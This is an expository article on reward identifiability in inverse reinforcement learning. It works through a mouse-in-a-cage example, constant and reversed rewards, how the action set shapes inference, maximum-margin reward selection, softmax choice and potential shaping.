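# Identifiability of Reward Functions in Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the Role of the Action Set

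## What does an inverse reinforcement learner try to infer?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of using the behaviour of an agent, such as a person, an animal or a robot, to infer what it wants. The learner, usually a computer program, observes the agent's choices and looks for a reward function that the agent could have been pursuing and that would account for those choices. A reward function gives a numerical score to states of the world, or to actions in those states. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program starts from a reward function and finds, largely by trial and error, behaviour that scores well on it. IRL is called inverse because it starts from the behaviour and infers the reward function.

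Many rewards usually explain an agent's behaviour equally well, and they can differ in important ways. Identifiability is the extent to which the evidence narrows down the possible rewards. More evidence does not always help. Even with unlimited observations, a learner may be unable to tell some rewards apart, or may infer the wrong one because it misunderstood which other actions the agent could have taken.

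### From reward to behaviour

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, a simple mathematical model of acting over time. It has a set of states, a set of actions the agent can take in each state (the action set), and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after the agent takes a given action in a given state. It also has a discount factor, γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for every step the agent has to wait for it. Together, these parts make up the environment, and a separate reward function R gives the agent a goal.

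Suppose a mouse is in a cage with two chambers, left and right, joined by a door. At every step it can stay or cross, and both actions always succeed. There is cheese on the right, so each step the mouse spends there has a reward of 1, and each step on the left has a reward of 0. The discount factor γ is 0.9. A policy specifies which action the mouse takes in each chamber, or the probability of each action if the mouse chooses randomly. The best policy is to cross when on the left and stay when on the right.

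Two quantities make "best" precise. The value V(s) of a state is the total discounted reward the mouse can expect from there on if it follows its policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the same total if the mouse takes action a now and follows the policy afterwards. A mouse that stays on the right forever collects V(right) = 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. A mouse that starts on the left and crosses gets nothing on the first step and then the same rewards one step later, so V(left) = Q(left, cross) = 0.9 × 10 = 9. Staying on the left for one more step before crossing gives Q(left, stay) = 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. On the right, staying is worth 10 and crossing is worth 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1. In both chambers, the better action is worth 0.9 more than the other.

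### From behaviour to reward

Now suppose the learner knows the environment but doesn't know about the cheese. It sees the mouse cross whenever it is on the left and stay whenever it is on the right, and it must infer R(left) and R(right). To do this, it needs a model of choice, which is a rule that links values to actions. The simplest is optimal choice, where the agent always takes an action with the highest Q. On that assumption, the mouse's behaviour implies only that R(right) is at least as large as R(left). The rewards that satisfy this condition form the consistent set. It contains the true pair, (0, 1), but also (0, 100), (−7, −6) and (5, 5). The last pair is included because every action is optimal when both sides have the same reward.

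Real agents are less tidy, and the most common alternative is softmax choice, also called Boltzmann-rational choice. Every action has some chance, and better actions have more:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/λ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/λ)

Here π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, the sum runs over every action b in the action set, and λ sets the amount of noise. The agent approaches optimal choice as λ shrinks towards zero and random choice as λ grows. With λ = 1, the mouse takes the better action about 71% of the time. A learner that knows λ and observes this percentage can infer a gap of 0.9 between the Q values, and from that a gap of exactly 1 between R(right) and R(left). This shrinks the set of consistent rewards from half a plane to a line. The reward is now identifiable up to an added constant, meaning that the rewards still in the set differ only by such a constant.

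Researchers read the noise in different ways. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey the economists' and the computer scientists' versions of the problem side by side. In the economists' models the agent picks its best option every time and only looks erratic, because the observer misses some of what the agent takes into account. Work on IRL more often gives the agent a direct taste for varied behaviour, and one early method treats the noise as plain error. The formula for a single choice comes out the same, though the readings part ways over whether the agent's Q should allow for noise in its own later choices. (In the mouse's cage this makes no difference. The gap is 0.9 either way.)

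The learner also makes an easily overlooked assumption that the reward attaches to chambers. This assumption restricts its hypothesis space, the set of candidate rewards it considers. If rewards can also attach to actions, the learner can perfectly explain an optimal mouse's behavior with a reward that gives a point for walking when the mouse is on the left, a point for sitting still when it is on the right, and nothing for where it ends up. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, list this kind of construction, which rewards whatever the agent happens to do and nothing else, among the problem's pathological solutions.

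The inference also depends on the action set. Suppose someone shuts the door while the mouse is on the left. The mouse has to stay there, so a learner that knows the door is shut learns nothing about its preferences from this. A learner that believes the door is open concludes from the same behavior that R(left) is at least as large as R(right). The assumed choice set is the set of options the learner believes the agent had. Here it wrongly includes crossing to the right, so the learner infers the reverse of the mouse's actual preference.

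### Ambiguity that matters and ambiguity that doesn't

With only two chambers and an open door, the ambiguity under optimal choice is mild. If we exclude ties, every reward in the consistent set is the cheese reward with different units and a different zero point. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this sort of ambiguity is superficial. They count two rewards as equivalent if they lead an agent to behave identically in every environment built on the same states. Adding a constant c to the reward of every state adds c/(1 − γ) to the value of every policy, and multiplying every reward by a positive number scales all the values equally, so neither changes how the policies rank. Amin and Singh also prove that no other changes preserve equivalence. Two rewards are equivalent exactly when rescaling each to run from 0 to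 1 makes them identical. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are equivalent to rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

This is the core of what they call representational unidentifiability. However, the units of reward are arbitrary only when the agent chooses optimally. A softmax agent with a fixed λ chooses its best action more often when its reward doubles, so a learner that knows λ can recover the scale, as it did with the mouse.

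Experimental unidentifiability arises when rewards that really differ lead to the same behaviour in the environment the learner observed. Amin and Singh give the example of an agent on a grid with some walls, which takes the shortest path to a square x from wherever it starts. The agent may be rewarded only at x, or it may also get a smaller reward at a second square, y, and so prefer a shortest route that passes through y when there is one. Both possibilities fit the observed behaviour, but watching the agent after the walls are moved can supply the missing information. In one layout, the agent's route shows that y is rewarding. In another, it heads for y whenever x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, which starts to show how large the two rewards are relative to each other.

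### Constant and reversed rewards

The pair (5, 5) in the mouse's consistent set is a degenerate reward, meaning that it fits the behaviour without explaining it. Constant rewards, the main case, make every action optimal, so no behaviour by an optimal agent can contradict them, however many environments we observe. Ng and Russell (2000) made degeneracy a central issue in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, but they used the word more broadly, for the large set of all rewards under which the observed policy is optimal.

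Amin and Singh classify constant rewards as a case of representational unidentifiability, because experiments cannot remove them. This seems slightly awkward, since a change of units preserves everything a reward implies about behaviour, whereas a constant reward implies nothing about behaviour. Their definition of success still treats constant rewards separately. An algorithm must return a reward equivalent to the true one whenever the true one is not constant, but it may return anything if the agent is indifferent, because an indifferent agent can act as though it had preferences and no method could detect this.

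A reversed reward, −R, is the true reward with its sign flipped, up to a choice of units and zero point. For the mouse, −R is 0 on the left and −1 on the right. If the learner is right about the mouse's options and about the mouse choosing optimally, a single crossing from left to right rules out −R. The shut-door example shows one way −R can become a candidate again.

Inferring a constant reward and inferring a reversed one are both errors, but they have different consequences when a machine acts on the result. Suppose a device carries the mouse between the chambers, starting from the left. With the true reward, it secures the mouse a value of 9. With a constant reward, it has no basis for choosing, and if it tosses a coin at every step, the mouse gets 4.5. With the reversed reward, it keeps the mouse on the left permanently, and the mouse gets 0. The two errors differ more sharply in a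 larger world. There, a machine that acts at random mostly achieves nothing in particular, though it isn't necessarily safe, while a machine that competently maximises −R seeks the worst outcome it can reach and does more damage the better it plans. The reversed reward is also harder to detect. A constant reward is easy to recognise because all its Q values tie, but a reversed one can have as much structure as the true reward, so its shape doesn't reveal the error.

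### Why not simply copy the policy?

If the learner only had to imitate the mouse in the same cage, it could record the mouse's policy and ignore rewards. Inferring the reward is useful because conditions change. Cao and colleagues draw on Robert Lucas's 1976 criticism of economic forecasting. Lucas argued that people's decision rules are responses to their circumstances, so a model fitted to the old rules fails when a government changes those circumstances, which is when the model is needed. The hope is that people's goals are more stable than their behavior.

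Rawat and Rust give several examples. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily and has hardly varied the rate, so economists could learn almost nothing from past data about the effects of a lower rate. They instead estimated what Danish car owners want and simulated their response. They found that lowering the tax on new cars and raising it on petrol could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue from cars and cut carbon emissions. In robotics, researchers trained a simulated four-legged "ant" and then disabled two of its legs. An imitation method whose learned score depended on the old body's dynamics failed completely, while a method designed to separate the reward from the dynamics let the ant learn a new crawling gait. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where a reward with 360 million parameters, estimated from 110 million trips,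 improved route quality by 16–24%.

Identifiability matters because rewards that fit behaviour equally well in the old environment can predict different behaviour in a new one. This is acceptable if the goal is only imitation, but anyone who wants the reward in order to predict behaviour in new conditions may find that the old behaviour doesn't determine those predictions.

### Where the problem came from

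The question is older than machine learning. Bellman and Kalaba (1963), in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, a RAND Corporation memorandum, asked which criteria would lead to a given optimal policy under given constraints, and solved some simple cases. A year later the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked whether optimal behaviour reveals the coefficients of a quadratic cost function. Obermayer and Muckler (1965), in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a report for NASA, applied the idea to people operating machines, assuming that a human operator is optimising something. They pointed out that with a free choice of loss function, any control system can count as optimal, even an unstable one. To avoid this degeneracy, they followed Kalman in admitting only linear systems with quadratic criteria, and required conditions such as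 stability. These restrictions shrank both the hypothesis space and the class of environments.

Economists also studied how to infer preferences from choices. In his 1938 theory of revealed preference, Paul Samuelson inferred consumers' preferences from their purchases. In the 1970s, Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa worked on recovering preferences from one-off decisions, and Thomas Sargent studied decisions made over time, using the demand for labour. The softmax formula, which economists call the multinomial logit, comes from Daniel McFadden's 1973 model of discrete choice. John Rust, the co-author of the survey, extended that model to sequences of choices in 1987.

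Russell (1998) posed the problem for machine learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* and, according to Cao and colleagues, already saw that it was ill-posed. Ng and Russell followed with the first algorithms, which they hoped would help model how humans and animals learn and build agents that behave successfully in a given domain. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* characterises all rewards under which a given policy is optimal before proposing any method for choosing one.

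## Which rewards does perfectly rational behaviour leave open?

Comparing R(left) with R(right) was enough to find the mouse's consistent set. For larger environments, the central theorem of *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* does the same job. It applies when the agent always chooses optimally, the learner knows the environment and the agent's whole policy π, and the reward attaches only to states. We can then write the reward as a list R with one entry per state, and π is optimal for R exactly when, for every action a,

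(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here P_a is a table of transition probabilities for action a, with one row for each current state. P_π is the corresponding table for the actions the agent picks. I is the identity matrix, and the inequality has to hold in every row.

Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025) derive the condition in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*. Under π, a state's value is its own reward plus the expected discounted value of the next state, so V = R + γP_πV, which gives V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R. The policy is optimal if the agent can never gain by taking any other action a once and then returning to π. (Checking single deviations is enough, because if none of them helps, a longer series of deviations doesn't help either.) The agent collects the current state's reward whichever action it takes, so that reward cancels from the comparison, leaving P_πV ≥ P_aV. This means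 that the action π chooses must lead to states at least as valuable, on average, as those a leads to. Substituting for V gives the theorem.

With n states and k actions, the formula has nk rows. In n of them, a is the action the agent chooses, and the row reduces to 0 ≥ 0. That leaves n(k − 1) inequalities, one for each state and each action the agent rejects there. A grid of 100 squares with five possible moves gives 400 inequalities.

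Some of the inequalities can be redundant. The mouse's cage has two states and two actions, so there are two inequalities, one for the rejected action in each state. On the left, the mouse rejects staying, which requires V(right) ≥ V(left). On the right, it rejects crossing, which requires the same inequality, and this simplifies to R(right) ≥ R(left).

If the mouse instead crosses at every step, from either side, only constant rewards fit its behaviour. Crossing from the left requires V(right) ≥ V(left), and crossing from the right requires V(left) ≥ V(right). The two values must then be equal, which happens only if R(left) = R(right).

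Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, represent each inequality as a vector with n coordinates. A reward fits if it makes an angle of at most 90 degrees with every one of these vectors. The paper sorts problems into three cases: no non-zero reward fits; non-zero rewards fit but always leave some rejected action tied with the chosen one; or some reward makes the policy strictly best. The first case, taken literally, never arises, because non-zero constant rewards always fit, as explained below. It makes more sense to ask whether any non-constant reward fits, and for the mouse that never stops crossing, none does. In the second case, if the learner has to estimate the transition probabilities from data, a tiny error can break a tie in either direction, and Komanduru and Honorio conclude that no finite sample is enough.

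### Adding and removing actions

If the agent has only one action, like the mouse behind a shut door, then k = 1 and the number of inequalities, n(k − 1), is zero, so every reward fits its behaviour.

Now suppose the agent gets a new action and declines it. Its policy stays the same, so P_π and the old inequalities do too, and the new action adds one inequality for each state where it is available. The consistent set shrinks unless the old inequalities already imply the new ones. For example, we could give the mouse a third action that crosses with probability one half. On the left, declining it requires V(right) to be at least the average of V(left) and V(right), which the old inequalities already imply. In general, declining an action that only mixes the outcomes of existing actions rules out no further rewards.

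A duplicate of the chosen action doesn't constrain the reward either, because its row in the transition table is the same as the chosen action's and the difference between them is zero. Amin and Singh use this in their experiments, which need an agent with just two actions. If the real agent has more, the experimenter can make each extra action a copy of one of the two.

If the agent takes the new action, the effect is less tidy. P_π changes, and since P_π appears inside the inverse, inequalities can change even in states where the agent does what it always did. Suppose the cage also has a loft, so far out of reach, and we build a one-way tunnel to it from the right-hand chamber. If the mouse ignores the tunnel, the learner keeps R(right) ≥ R(left) and adds R(right) ≥ R(loft). If the mouse goes through the tunnel, the learner gets R(loft) ≥ R(right), and the meaning of its crossing from the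 left changes as well. The mouse is now only passing through the right-hand chamber on its way to the loft, and with γ = 0.9 the inequality for crossing becomes

0.1 × R(right) + 0.9 × R(loft) ≥ R(left)

A reward of 5 on the left, 0 on the right and 10 in the loft satisfies this, although the old inequality excluded it. So the new set of consistent rewards isn't a subset of the old one. A learner that saw the mouse before and after we built the tunnel should accept only the rewards that satisfy both sets of inequalities.

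A one-off choice makes it easier to see how much each action set reveals. Suppose an agent stands at a junction with doors to some of three rooms, A, B and C, and can never leave the room it enters. It prefers A to B and B to C. If we ignore ties, the learner starts with six possible rankings.

| Observed choices | What they imply | Rankings left |
|---|---|---|
| A from {A, B} | A over B | ABC, ACB, CAB |
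| A from {A, B, C} | A over B, A over C | ABC, ACB |
| A from {A, B}, and B from {B, C} | A over B, B over C | ABC |

Adding C to the first menu rules out more reward functions, because the agent declines C. The pair of two-way choices rules out more than the single three-way choice, even though each supplies two inequalities. A over B and B over C together imply A over C, whereas A over B and A over C leave B and C unordered.

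The largest action set is therefore not always the best one for the learner. As long as A is available, the agent has no reason to do anything that distinguishes B from C. Removing the option the agent chose forces it to choose again among the rest, whereas removing one it declined can only deprive the learner of an inequality. With ten rooms, removing the agent's chosen room each time would reveal the whole ranking in nine choices.

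### Why constant rewards always survive

No behaviour can exclude a constant reward. If every state has the same reward, every state also has the same value, so the chosen and rejected actions lead to equal values and all n(k − 1) inequalities in the theorem hold as 0 ≥ 0. In the geometric picture, constant rewards are perpendicular to every arrow that any action in any environment could produce.

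Recent methods have the same problem. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) combine the behaviour of several imperfect agents by allowing each to fall short of optimal by a stated amount. They prove that adding an agent never enlarges the set of rewards that fit, and that it strictly shrinks the set if the agent shows enough new behaviour and is close enough to optimal. They also require the reward to be non-negative and to sum to 1 over all state-action pairs. This excludes the all-zero reward, but a reward that is equal for every pair still satisfies all the constraints, and they warn that a solver may return it.

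Behaviour alone does not rule out constant rewards, so excluding them requires a prior judgement about agents. There may be a good reason to make that judgement. Constant rewards are a very small part of the consistent set, and Rawat and Rust note that a decision problem generically has a unique best action, so complete indifference would be a coincidence.

Amin and Singh do not require their learner to recognise an indifferent agent, one whose reward is constant. They show that requiring this would make its other answers wrong. If an indifferent mouse makes exactly the same moves as a mouse that wants cheese, the learner must give the same answer for both. A learner that always recognises indifference must answer "constant", which is wrong for the mouse that wants cheese. An indifferent agent could match any other agent's moves in the same way, so the learner would have to answer "constant"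 every time.

If the mouse crosses at every step, a learner can correctly conclude that the reward is constant. This is not a counterexample, because a constant reward makes the mouse indifferent, so it might just as well have stayed still.

### Why the exact reversal doesn't

Constant rewards are consistent with the policy because they turn every inequality into an equality. The true reward R fits when D_aR ≥ 0 for every action a, where D_a = (P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹. Its reversal −R fits when D_aR ≤ 0 for every a. Both therefore fit only if D_aR = 0 for every a, which means the agent is indifferent among all its actions in every state.

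One strict preference is enough to rule out −R. If a single rejected action is worse than the chosen one under R, some entry of D_aR is positive, and the same entry is negative for −R. Changing the units or zero point of −R doesn't help. The learner doesn't need to know which preference is strict or how strong it is, and two options with different values are enough. If the agent has only one option, or all its options have the same effects, every reward function remains possible, including −R.

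The proof assumes that the learner sees the whole policy. Suppose a mouse can enter either a nest, where it receives reward 0 forever, or a room with two further exits, one to cheese (1 per step) and one to a trap (−1 per step). Call this reward R. The mouse enters the room, which it strictly prefers to the nest because it plans to go on to the cheese, but a mouse with reward −R would make the same move on its way to the trap. When the learner has seen only part of a policy, Amin and Singh count a reward as consistent if some optimal policy for it agrees with the observed steps. By that standard, R and −R are both consistent with the first move, but −R is ruled out when the mouse turns towards the cheese. In general, the learner can rule out −R if it observes a state where the agent has a strict preference and also sees where the agent's policy leads from there.

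A learner that sees the agent's whole policy can still get much of the agent's ranking backwards. If the true ranking is ABC, the agent's choice of A from {A, B, C} rules out the exact reversal, CBA, but does not rule out ACB, which has B and C in the wrong order. With ten rooms, a single choice eliminates nine tenths of the possible rankings, including the exact reversal, and leaves 362,880. All of these put the agent's favourite first, but one of them exactly reverses the order of the other nine rooms. A machine that acts on that ranking chooses the best room for the agent while the favourite is available, but chooses the worst room if the favourite is unavailable.

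The same freedom exists in longer problems. Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022), in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the consistent set in terms of an action's advantage, which is how much better or worse it is than following the policy. The actions the agent takes must have an advantage of zero, and the ones it doesn't take can have any advantage that isn't positive. Nothing restricts their order. (A softmax agent's mistakes would reveal it.)

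Excluding −R guarantees only that the learner won't believe the agent is aiming for the worst available outcome. The learner can still be wrong about the rewards of the options the agent passed over.

### Picking one reward anyway

Many applications need a single reward, so the learner has to choose one from the consistent set. Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from its alternatives. For each state, take the chosen action's lead over the best rejected one, add up these leads, and subtract a penalty for large rewards. The learner picks the R that maximises

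Σ_s min_{a ≠ π(s)} (P_π(s) − P_a(s))(I − γP_π)⁻¹R − w Σ_s |R(s)|

subject to the theorem's inequalities and a limit on the size of each reward. P_π(s) and P_a(s) are the rows of the two tables for state s. The limit is necessary because otherwise the learner could widen every lead indefinitely by multiplying R. The weight w controls the penalty, which tends to set the rewards of most states to exactly zero. A computer can solve this quickly as a linear program.

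In the mouse's cage, both leads equal R(right) − R(left). If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the learner maximises 2[R(right) − R(left)] − w(|R(left)| + |R(right)|). For any w below 2, it assigns −1 to the left and 1 to the right, which is the cheese reward in different units. For w above 2, the penalty outweighs the leads and the learner assigns 0 to both sides, which is a constant reward, the kind the rule was meant to avoid.

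Zhu and colleagues prove that every problem has a critical weight like this, and suggest setting w just below it to get the simplest reward that still explains some of the behaviour. They also warn that the program tends to return all zeros when an agent alternates between conflicting subgoals, such as a snake chasing moving food. The mouse that keeps crossing might be similar if it eats on one side and drinks on the other. Zhu and colleagues handle such cases by splitting the behaviour into stretches and inferring a reward for each.

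The maximum-margin rule is a heuristic because the behaviour gives no reason to favour rewards with wide leads. Suppose A, B and C are really worth 1, 0.9 and 0, and the agent chooses A from all three. With a small penalty, the rule returns 1, −1 and −1. This correctly ranks A first, but it turns a near tie between A and B into the widest gap the limits allow. If the agent then has to choose between B for certain and a coin toss between A and C, it takes B, which is worth 0.9 against an average of 0.5 for the toss. The rule's reward wrongly predicts the toss, since it values B at −1 and the toss at an average of 0. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this kind of effect as a bias that maximum-margin methods introduce into the learned reward.

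Amin and Singh faced an arbitrary choice when they extended the rule to several environments. They could sum the leads over every pair of environment and state, or take each state's smallest lead across all environments and sum those. They saw arguments for both but concluded that "ultimately any such objective is heuristic". They chose the second option because the program stays manageable as more environments are added.

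The rule has had mixed results in tests on a single environment. Amin and Singh used 10 × 10 grids in which one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. They tried 100 random layouts of walls and a range of penalty weights, and even with the best combination, the estimated reward of at least one square was off by more than 5. Zhu and colleagues report a better result on a 16 × 16 grid. The reward they recovered had a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the true one (1 would mean they were proportional), and the best policy under it matched 94% of the true policy's actions.

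These findings are compatible because cosine similarity measures the overall pattern and ignores scale, while Amin and Singh measured the worst error on any one square. The 94% match is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the program's constraints already force the observed policy to be optimal for the returned reward. A high match in the same grid is therefore expected, and the mismatches are presumably squares where two actions tie. A match in a grid with different walls would have been stronger evidence.

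Other rules avoid some of these problems. Komanduru and Honorio require every rejected action to be worse than the chosen one by at least a fixed amount, then choose the smallest reward that achieves this. This rules out constant rewards, but the method works only when some reward makes the policy strictly best. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, object to choosing arbitrarily among the rewards that fit, because studies have found that methods that do so often fail in new environments. They recommend the average of the consistent set instead. The set is unbounded, so they must choose which part to average over, and they show that the obvious choice, all rewards between −1 and 1, implicitly treats some policies as more likely than others.

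None of these rules can recover the order of B and C from the agent's choice of A. That choice provides the same evidence about B as about C, so any rule that treats the two alike must give them equal rewards. For example, averaging all reward functions with values between −1 and 1 that rank A first gives 0.5 for A and −0.25 for each of the others.

Kim and colleagues instead use outside information, a baseline policy that the learner already believes is worse than the demonstrators'. Among the rewards that fit, they pick the one that gives the demonstrators the largest lead over this baseline. A constant reward gives no lead, so they never pick it when another fitting reward gives a positive lead. They tested this on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. Under the learned reward, the truly optimal policy fell short of the best possible score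 by 0.389 with one demonstrator and 0.043 with twenty. The selection rule stayed the same, so the improvement came from the extra demonstrators.

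## How much does noisy behaviour reveal?

When an optimal agent picks room A out of A, B and C, the learner gets no evidence about whether the agent prefers B or C. A softmax agent sometimes picks B or C as well. If it picks B more often than C, the learner can conclude that the agent prefers B to C, and the ratio of the two frequencies indicates by how much.

The softmax formula makes this exact. If we divide the probability of one action by the probability of another in the same state, the sums cancel, and taking natural logarithms gives

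Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) = λ log(π(a | s)/π(b | s))

A softmax policy therefore gives the size of every difference, including the differences between actions the agent rarely takes.

Suppose an agent in a world with only one state repeatedly pulls one of three levers, A, B and C. It pulls A with probability 0.5, B with probability 0.3 and C with probability 0.2, and λ is 1. The future is worth the same whichever lever it pulls, so the differences in Q are differences in immediate reward. A's reward exceeds B's by log(0.5/0.3) = 0.511 and C's by log(0.5/0.2) = 0.916. Rewards of 0, −0.511 and −0.916 fit this behaviour, and so do the same three numbers with any constant added, so only the zero point is unknown.

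### What stays unknown with more than one state

With several states, Q combines the immediate reward of an action with the value of the place it leads to, and the probabilities depend only on the total. Cao and colleagues work out exactly how much this leaves open. In their model, the agent receives a bonus at every step equal to λ times the entropy of its choice. Entropy, −Σ π log π, measures how unpredictable the choice is. An agent that maximises reward plus bonus follows the softmax formula, and the value of a state becomes

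V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/λ)

which is a smoothed version of the highest Q. The policy then simplifies to π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ).

Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues starts from a policy that gives every action some probability, and from any function v that assigns a number to each state. Exactly one reward produces that policy and has v as its value function:

R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

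Here E[v(s′)] is the average of v over the states that may follow action a in state s. The policy determines the first term, but the behaviour does not constrain v.

Half of the proof is rearrangement. The simplified policy formula gives Q = V + λ log π, and by definition Q is the immediate reward plus γE[V(s′)]. Equating the two shows that any reward that produces the policy has the stated form, where v is that reward's value function V.

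The other half has to show that if we make up a v and build a reward from it, the agent's value function V really is v. Let g = (V − v)/λ. Substituting the made-up reward into the formula for V gives

exp(g(s)) = Σ π(a | s) exp(γE[g(s′)])

Call the smallest value of g over all states m and the largest M. The right-hand side is an average of terms that all lie between exp(γm) and exp(γM). In the state where g is smallest, this means m ≥ γm, and since γ is below 1, m can't be negative. In the state where g is largest, M ≤ γM, so M can't be positive. Then g is zero everywhere and V = v. (Cao and colleagues reach the same two bounds through Jensen's inequality.)

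In the mouse example, again with λ = 1, the learner can choose any difference between v(right) and v(left) if rewards can depend on actions as well as chambers. Each choice gives a reward that fits the behaviour perfectly. Each row of the table has a constant added so that the reward for staying on the left is 0.

| v(right) − v(left) | Left, stay | Left, cross | Right, stay | Right, cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
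| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | 1.8 | 0.8 | −1 |

A difference of 1 gives the original explanation, in which the mouse wants the cheese. With a difference of 0, the mouse doesn't care where it is, but likes crossing when on the left and sitting still when on the right. With a difference of −1, it would rather be on the left, but enjoys crossing so much that it keeps leaving. Noise in the mouse's behaviour doesn't help to tell these explanations apart. The learner in the first mouse example avoided the problem only by assuming that rewards depend only on the chamber.

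This matters for a machine that moves the mouse instead of letting it walk, because the machine needs to know which chamber the mouse prefers, and each of the three rewards implies a different answer. Cao and colleagues point out that many IRL methods implicitly treat v as constant, which amounts to assuming that the agent cares only about the immediate reward.

Counting dimensions gives the same result. With n states and k actions, there are nk unknown rewards. The policy gives only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves n degrees of freedom, one for each value v(s). In a grid of 100 squares with five moves, the learner has 500 unknowns and 400 equations.

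The unidentified share of the dimensions is n/(nk), or 1/k, which is a half with two actions and a tenth with ten. Adding actions lowers this share, but the number of unidentified dimensions stays at n because each new action adds n unknown rewards along with n new observations. One of these dimensions is the added constant. With a single state it is the only one, so the rewards in the lever example could be identified up to that constant.

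### Potential shaping

The free part of the reward has a name from earlier work. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell studied what happens when a designer adds a term to a reward based on a potential, Φ, which is any function of the state. With the sign that Kang (2026) uses in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, potential shaping replaces R(s, a) by

R(s, a) + Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)]

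Every state's value rises by Φ(s), and so does the Q of every action there. The comparison between actions therefore comes out as before.

Consider an agent with two states, x and y, two actions, stay and switch, and a discount factor of 0.9. Its reward is zero everywhere, so it chooses evenly. Now set Φ to 0 at x and 1 at y:

| State and action | Calculation | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| x, stay | 0 − 0.9 × 0 | 0 |
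| x, switch | 0 − 0.9 × 1 | −0.9 |
| y, stay | 1 − 0.9 × 1 | 0.1 |
| y, switch | 1 − 0.9 × 0 | 1 |

The agent chooses evenly in both states under this reward, even though the reward seems to describe an agent that hates going to y and loves leaving it. Entering y gives a reward of −0.9. Leaving one step later gives 1, which is worth 0.9 when discounted to the time of entry. If the agent instead stays at y forever, it collects 0.1 per step, which also adds up to 1 after discounting. Leaving aside the entropy bonus, every option from y is worth 1 and every option from x is worth 0.

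Ng, Harada and Russell proved that potential shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment. Observing an optimal agent in one environment leaves more than shaping undetermined, because the agent's choices don't reveal how it ranks the actions it rejects. A softmax agent's noisy choices leave only shaping undetermined, since two rewards on state-action pairs produce the same softmax policy if and only if they differ by potential shaping.

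Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, also let the reward depend on the next state. This adds another ambiguity, because the agent responds only to an action's average reward. If an action can lead to either of two states, raising the reward for one and lowering it for the other doesn't change the agent's behaviour as long as the average stays the same. The reward for a transition that never happens can take any value. Skalse and colleagues prove their result for an agent whose Q is calculated as if it will choose optimally from the next step on. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the same answer for that agent and for one that allows for its own later noise.

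Impossible transitions can matter when the environment changes. Suppose the switch at y breaks, so that pulling it leaves the agent at y. If the learner has stored the shaped reward by state and action, pulling the broken switch earns 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 10. Entering y from x is then worth −0.9 + 0.9 × 10 = 8.1, against 0 for staying at x. The learner therefore predicts that the agent will strongly prefer y, when in fact the agent has no preferences. Storing a separate reward for each next state could prevent this, since shaping would assign only 0.1 to remaining at y. But the learner has never seen the switch fail, so it can't infer that reward from its data.

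### Can the reversed reward still fit?

Reversing the signs of the levers' rewards changes them from 0, −0.511 and −0.916 to 0, 0.511 and 0.916. The predicted probabilities become 0.194 for A, 0.323 for B and 0.484 for C, which do not match the observed 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

In the general case, R and −R are indistinguishable if and only if the agent gives every action the same probability in every state. This follows from the result on shaping. If R and −R produce the same policy, their difference, 2R, must be a shaping term, so R is one too. R is then a shaped version of the zero reward, under which the agent chooses uniformly in every state. Conversely, if the policy is uniform, the zero reward fits it, so R and −R are both shaping terms and both fit. Changing the units or zero point of −R doesn't affect the argument, because a constant is itself a shaping term.

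As with an optimal agent, this requires observing the whole policy. In the earlier example of the nest and the room with two exits, the mouse enters the room with the same probability under R and −R, so the learner still has to see which exit the mouse favours.

Noise also changes how the learner rules out −R. A softmax agent can take any action under any reward, so no single choice rules out a reward. One pull of lever C is even more likely under −R (0.484) than under R (0.2). But if R is the true reward, each pull multiplies the odds in its favour by about 1.32 on average, so twenty typical pulls raise even odds to about 250 to 1.

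This assumes that the learner knows λ. If it knows only that λ is positive, it can't recover the scale of the reward. With λ = 2 instead of 1, the inferred reward gaps between the levers double to 1.02 and 1.83, but A is still best and C still worst, so −R is still ruled out. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) sets λ to 1 and measures rewards in the resulting units, because the scale of the reward can't be separated from the noise by observing behaviour.

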